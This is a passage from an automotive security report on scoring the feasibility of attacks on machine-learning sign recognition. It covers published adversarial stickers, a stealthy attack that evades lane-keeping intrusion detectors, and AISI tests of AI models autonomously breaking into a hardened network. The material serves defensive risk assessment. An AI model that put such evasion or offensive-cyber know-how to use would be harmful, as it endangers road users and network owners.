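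For example, an expert might need six weeks to develop and apply a new attack, which scores 5 points for time and 5 for expertise in identification. Once the attack is mature, a proficient person can apply it to the same chip in under a week, which scores 2 points for each. If the other points stay the same, a chip's total of 27 drops to 21, and its resistance rating falls from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic although the chip is unchanged.

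The scheme also requires evaluators to rate an attack as an outsider would experience it, even if their own laboratory may need only days because it has kept its procedures from attacking several similar chips. If a carmaker's engineer completes a second sticker search in five days by reusing her scripts from the first, five days is likewise the right figure only if those scripts are public.

Nobody sets a date when an attack on a machine learning model counts as mature, so a carmaker has to choose its own criterion. The publication date of a paper is too early. Hamon and Junklewitz could not reliably produce robust patches even with the published code for their sign attack. A better criterion is whether someone outside the original team has made the method work on a comparable model.

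The smartcard scheme's worst case assumes that a later attacker has the complete script. This is probably more realistic for attacks on sign recognition than for attacks on cards, because many people who develop sign attacks are researchers who publish their work, and someone who only wants cars to fail loses nothing by sharing a pattern.

### What publication does to the sticker's score

The effect of a publication depends on what it makes public. The table gives new ratings for two of the earlier sticker attacks, one that needs the carmaker's guarded weights and one that uses a public substitute model. The points are in the usual order: time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment.

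| What has become public | Guarded weights | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers only | 4 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 22, low | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, high |
| Working code that a proficient person can use within a week | 1 + 3 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 16, medium | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, high |
| The model's weights | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11, high | 11, high |
| A tested pattern, ready to print | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, high | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, high |

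Once a tested pattern is public, how its inventor made it no longer affects the rating. A layman can print it in a day without knowing anything about the model, so the attack scores only one point, for needing a few minutes of access to the sign. The guarded-weights attack moves from low to high feasibility, and with severe impact its risk value in the example matrix of ISO/SAE 21434 rises to 5.

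The sum for the substitute-model attack also drops by ten points, but its grade was already high, so the risk value stays at 5. The grade alone doesn't show that anyone with a printer can now carry out an attack that used to require an expert. If 200 people could have made the sticker before and 200,000 can print it now, and each is as likely to try as before, the expected number of attacks is a thousand times larger. The engineer should therefore record the sum next to the grade, and treat a large fall in the sum as a change even if the grade stays the same.

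The last row applies only to the software version the pattern was tested on. A retrained model may recognise the sign again, but an attacker can use the public code to compute a new pattern, so the score returns to 5 rather than 11.

### One pattern for every copy of a model

All cars of a type usually run the same model, so a pattern that fools one car can fool the rest. Smartcard evaluators face the same problem with shared keys. In the Joint Interpretation Library's example, an attack that takes a week is not practical against a card that contains only its own key, because the issuer blocks that key within days of a reported loss. If the card contains a key that the whole system shares, an attack may be worth carrying out even if it takes a year. O'Donoghue writes in his slides that "scaling of attacks is catastrophic".

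Breier and Hou list a 2008 attack on a car's remote keyless entry system, in which researchers cloned one transmitter using ten recordings of the system's power consumption. Once they had the manufacturer's key, they could clone other transmitters from two overheard radio messages. In eight of the ten published attacks that Breier and Hou examined, the attacker obtained something that all units share or defeated a mechanism that other protections depend on.

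Each failure takes less effort when an attack pattern is shared across many sites. Suppose two people spend a total of 208 hours developing a hiding sticker. They put up 100 copies at ten minutes each, 200 cars of the type pass each copy, and 2.6% of the cars miss the sign. That gives 520 missed signs for about 225 hours, or 26 minutes per missed sign. If the pattern worked at only one junction, the same 208 hours would produce about five missed signs, at 40 hours each. The effort score is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to state separately how far an attack reaches.

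Unlike a stolen key, a sticker does not work every time. A carmaker can also replace a model with a software update, whereas the smartcard scheme assumes that three to five years pass before a new generation of cards replaces the old one. If a carmaker retrains its model every three months, a pattern that takes six months to develop is out of date before it is finished. This holds only if old patterns fail on new versions, which the carmaker has to test.

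An attack's reach also depends on how well it works on other signs and models. The universal stickers could be used on any street sign, though only in virtual tests. Stickers meant to hide a sign seldom worked on commercial cars, while DiffSign's newer false signs did much better. A universal jailbreak covers many requests to one language model but may not work on another company's model.

The usual remedy for key theft is to give each vehicle its own key, so that one theft affects one car. A carmaker could similarly train several different sign-recognition models and spread them over the fleet. The DiffSign results suggest that this would protect less than separate keys do, because an adversarial pattern can work on a model the attacker has never seen. They also suggest that a test in which an attack fails to transfer quickly becomes outdated, since the next method may overfit less to its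 substitute model.

### An attack that stopped needing inside knowledge

A rating can also fall because attackers no longer need something the attack used to require. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) compares two versions of an attack that gives a car's lane-keeping function false data about the car's position. Both versions aim to stay below the alarm thresholds of the car's intrusion detectors, five of which are trained models, so this is also an evasion attack. The older version needs confidential design data, while the newer one needs only recordings of the car's normal network traffic.

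| Factor | With design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Sum** | **21 (low)** | **8 (high)** |

Of the 13 points that disappear, seven are for knowledge and three each for time and expertise. The attacker loses no effectiveness in return. In simulation, both versions moved the car 1.25 metres sideways, enough to cross the lane edge 0.9 metres away, and no detector raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples, compared with 1% in normal driving. A carmaker that had rated the attack's feasibility as low because its design documents were confidential would have relied on secrecy that no longer hindered the attacker.

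The evidence is a simulation of a 380 kg test vehicle at 20 km/h, and the researchers assigned the points themselves. The feasibility stays high if any single factor except the window of opportunity rises by one level. If the attacker has to work on a stranger's car, which Breier and Hou would rate as difficult, the sum becomes 14 and the feasibility drops to medium. The elapsed time of one week assumes that the attacker already has the method, so the score of 8 applies only to someone repeating a known attack.

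The study also exposes a gap in the risk value. Cruder attacks, such as sending random values, pushed the car out of its lane as well, and at least one monitor flagged between 66% and 100% of their samples. They get the same maximum risk value of 5 as the stealthy attack, because none of the five factors covers detection. The researchers therefore propose a detection-evasion factor E for the risk formula:

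R = 1 + I · F · E,

where E is 1 minus the highest alarm rate among the monitors. The stealthy attack has an E of 0.98 and keeps a risk value of 4.91, while the random values drop to 1.01.

The idea is useful, but the factor assumes that an alarm prevents the harm. A car that detects the false data but has no safe way to react still leaves its lane. The alarm rate per sample is also a poor measure of whether anybody notices the attack. One of the cruder attacks, which freezes the reported position, keeps a risk value of 2.35 because the best monitor misses a third of the samples, even though that monitor raises thousands of alarms in ten seconds, which would be hard to overlook. A monitor that checks a thousand samples a second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises about ten false alarms a second, so the car cannot act on single alarms.

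An engineer can avoid these problems by testing the whole path with the detectors switched on and a defined reaction to their alarms. If the car reacts in time, the attack has failed; otherwise, she rates it on the five factors as usual. The rating scale doesn't change, and she gives credit for a detector only when she has seen it work.

### AI assistance to attackers

The points tables are based on what human attackers need. Language models that can work on their own for hours put those points in doubt, especially for time and expertise. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, in 2025 a model for the first time completed a cyber task that requires up to ten years of experience.

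In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate weakness. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
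| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the solution took just over five hours and that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Five hours was the fastest run, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The five months are the builders' time, so they don't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

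The conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and one Windows protection for stored credentials was disabled. A router error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI calls "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). However, AISI regards its results as a lower bound, since better tools or a human helper might improve them.

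A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports less dramatic results. GPT-6 Astra solved every vulnerability research task, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it barely improved at evading detection (52%, up from 51%) and had no success against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's evasion result matters for the window of opportunity, because an attacker who is soon noticed has less time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the AISI tests give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

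### How to score an attacker who has a model

There are no agreed points yet for attacks that use AI agents. O'Donoghue's expert group lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic under elapsed time. Until the group agrees on how to rate it, an engineer can rate the person as the attacker and the AI model as equipment. A model that anyone can download is standard equipment. A leading model without its safeguards is closer to bespoke equipment, because its distribution is restricted.

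The table applies this to an imagined network break-in. The levels in all three columns are assumptions.

| Factor | Human team | Proficient person, restricted model | Proficient person, downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months: 17 | up to 1 week: 1 | up to 1 week: 1 |
| Expertise | multiple experts: 8 | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
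| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | bespoke: 7 | standard: 0 |
| **Sum** | **26 (very low)** | **12 (high)** | **5 (high)** |

The "proficient" entry has the least support. AISI did not measure how much its models help a human attacker, and a person who has to set up the model, notice its mistakes and get it through the first defences may need to be an expert. If the last two columns use "expert" instead, their sums are 15 and 8. Feasibility is then medium with the restricted model and high with the downloadable one, so the grade depends on when such a model becomes freely available.

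Downloadable models may soon match the cyber abilities of current leading closed models. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable model trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects downloadable models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

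### What the measurements leave open about attacks on models

AISI tested the models on breaking into a network, not on computing a sticker that fools a camera, and success at one task is weak evidence about the other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a language model's effect on an attack one step at a time. The estimator starts with the attacker's success rate at that step without a language model, then judges how the rate would change with a model just capable of solving a stated benchmark task. Under the instructions, the estimator also allows for the time people lose to the model's errors, and for uncertainty that grows as the benchmark and the attack step come from more distant fields.

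Taking the sticker attack apart in this way shows where AI might matter. Rebuilding a published method is programming work, and an AI model may speed it up. Printing stickers and driving past signs takes as long as before. If desk work takes D days, physical work takes W days and the model makes desk work k times as fast, the total is

T = W + D/k.

Suppose a first attacker needs 40 days at the desk and 20 on the road. If the desk work becomes k = 10 times faster, the total falls from 60 days to 24. The time score on the automotive table falls from 17 to 4, and the public-substitute attack moves from 24 points (low) to 11 (high). If the attack had taken 26 days to begin with, it would already be rated high, and no speed-up would change its grade. The value of k is a guess, and nobody has shown that AI models make better stickers. But the example shows that the ratings to check first are those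 that depend on a time score of 17 or 19 for work done mostly at a computer.

The network results apply more directly to the steps before the attack on the model. The carmaker's weights and training images are on a company network, and the rating of 22 for the guarded-weights sticker depends on outsiders not getting in. If an attacker can use a restricted AI model to steal the weights and still finish the whole job within a month, she no longer needs anyone to give her confidential information, so the score is 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 18, which is medium. With a downloadable model, the score is 11, which is high. The rating of 27 for poisoning the carmaker's own recordings depends on the same network. Zero Energy is not a carmaker's network, but an engineer who gives points for secrecy now needs evidence about the carmaker's network as well as an access list.

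### Keeping a rating up to date

Breier and Hou name three events that reopen a decision about hardware attacks: a change in the architecture or in the attackers under consideration, a new secret or security decision in the unit, and the publication of an attack on a component family that the car uses. The carmaker's cybersecurity team has to monitor for such publications for as long as the carmaker supports the vehicle. A model component needs a longer list of events, with a named team responsible for each.

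| Event | What to re-score | Who watches |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a method, code or pattern for a comparable model | Time, expertise, success rate | Security monitoring |
| Weights, training data or design documents leak | Knowledge | Incident response |
| A more capable AI model becomes downloadable, or a tool becomes cheap | Time, expertise, equipment | Security monitoring |
| The model, the camera or a data supplier changes | All factors and the success rate | Model developers |
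| Drivers or fleet data reveal tampered signs | Success rate, allowance for attacks | Fleet operations |
| The function gains authority, for example over the brakes | Impact, expected attackers | Safety team |

A supplier often trains the model while the carmaker sees the fleet data, so their contract should state who watches for what and how soon each must tell the other.

Monitoring misses things, so every rating also needs an expiry date. Suppose relevant publications appear at random at an average rate of λ per month, and the monitoring team catches a share m of them. The chance that it has missed at least one after t months is 1 − exp(−λ(1 − m)t). If the carmaker tolerates a chance of q, the rating can stand for

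t = −ln(1 − q) / (λ(1 − m)).

If a relevant publication appears every nine months on average and the team accepts a 20% chance of having missed one (q = 20%), a rating that nobody monitors expires after two months. If the team catches 80% of publications, the rating lasts ten months. These figures are rough because publications tend to come in bursts.

A rating needs an earlier expiry date if it depends on a leading AI model being hard to obtain. The engineer can set that date using the shortest measured lag between leading and downloadable models, which is four months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a rating that treats its abilities as restricted should expire in mid-March 2027. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also asks them to review risks they have already accepted, according to Diario TI. In a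 TARA, these are the risks that the carmaker retained and recorded as cybersecurity claims, and perhaps nobody has reviewed them since.

When new information changes a band, the engineer first tries the published pattern or method on her own unit, because many attacks don't transfer. While she tests, she uses the higher feasibility rating. If the attack works, she recalculates the risk value and finds everything that cites the old rating: the TARA, the assurance claim and any feasibility target in a supplier's contract. The carmaker then withdraws the claim or restates it with the new score and date.

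The carmaker also needs a measure that works before a new model is ready. The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, but retraining and testing a sign model is likely to take weeks. In the meantime, the carmaker could have cars rely on a map of known stop signs, or no longer use sign recognition to control the brakes.

The engineer may raise the rating again only after testing the new model against the published pattern and new patterns that she computes with the published method. She should keep every pattern that has worked and test each release against all of them, since retraining can bring an old weakness back.

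Cars may stay on the road for years after the carmaker stops supporting them, when nobody is watching for newly published attacks or shipping a new model. The last rating before support ends should therefore be the score for a follower (an attacker who repeats a published attack), which is 1 for a sticker attack.
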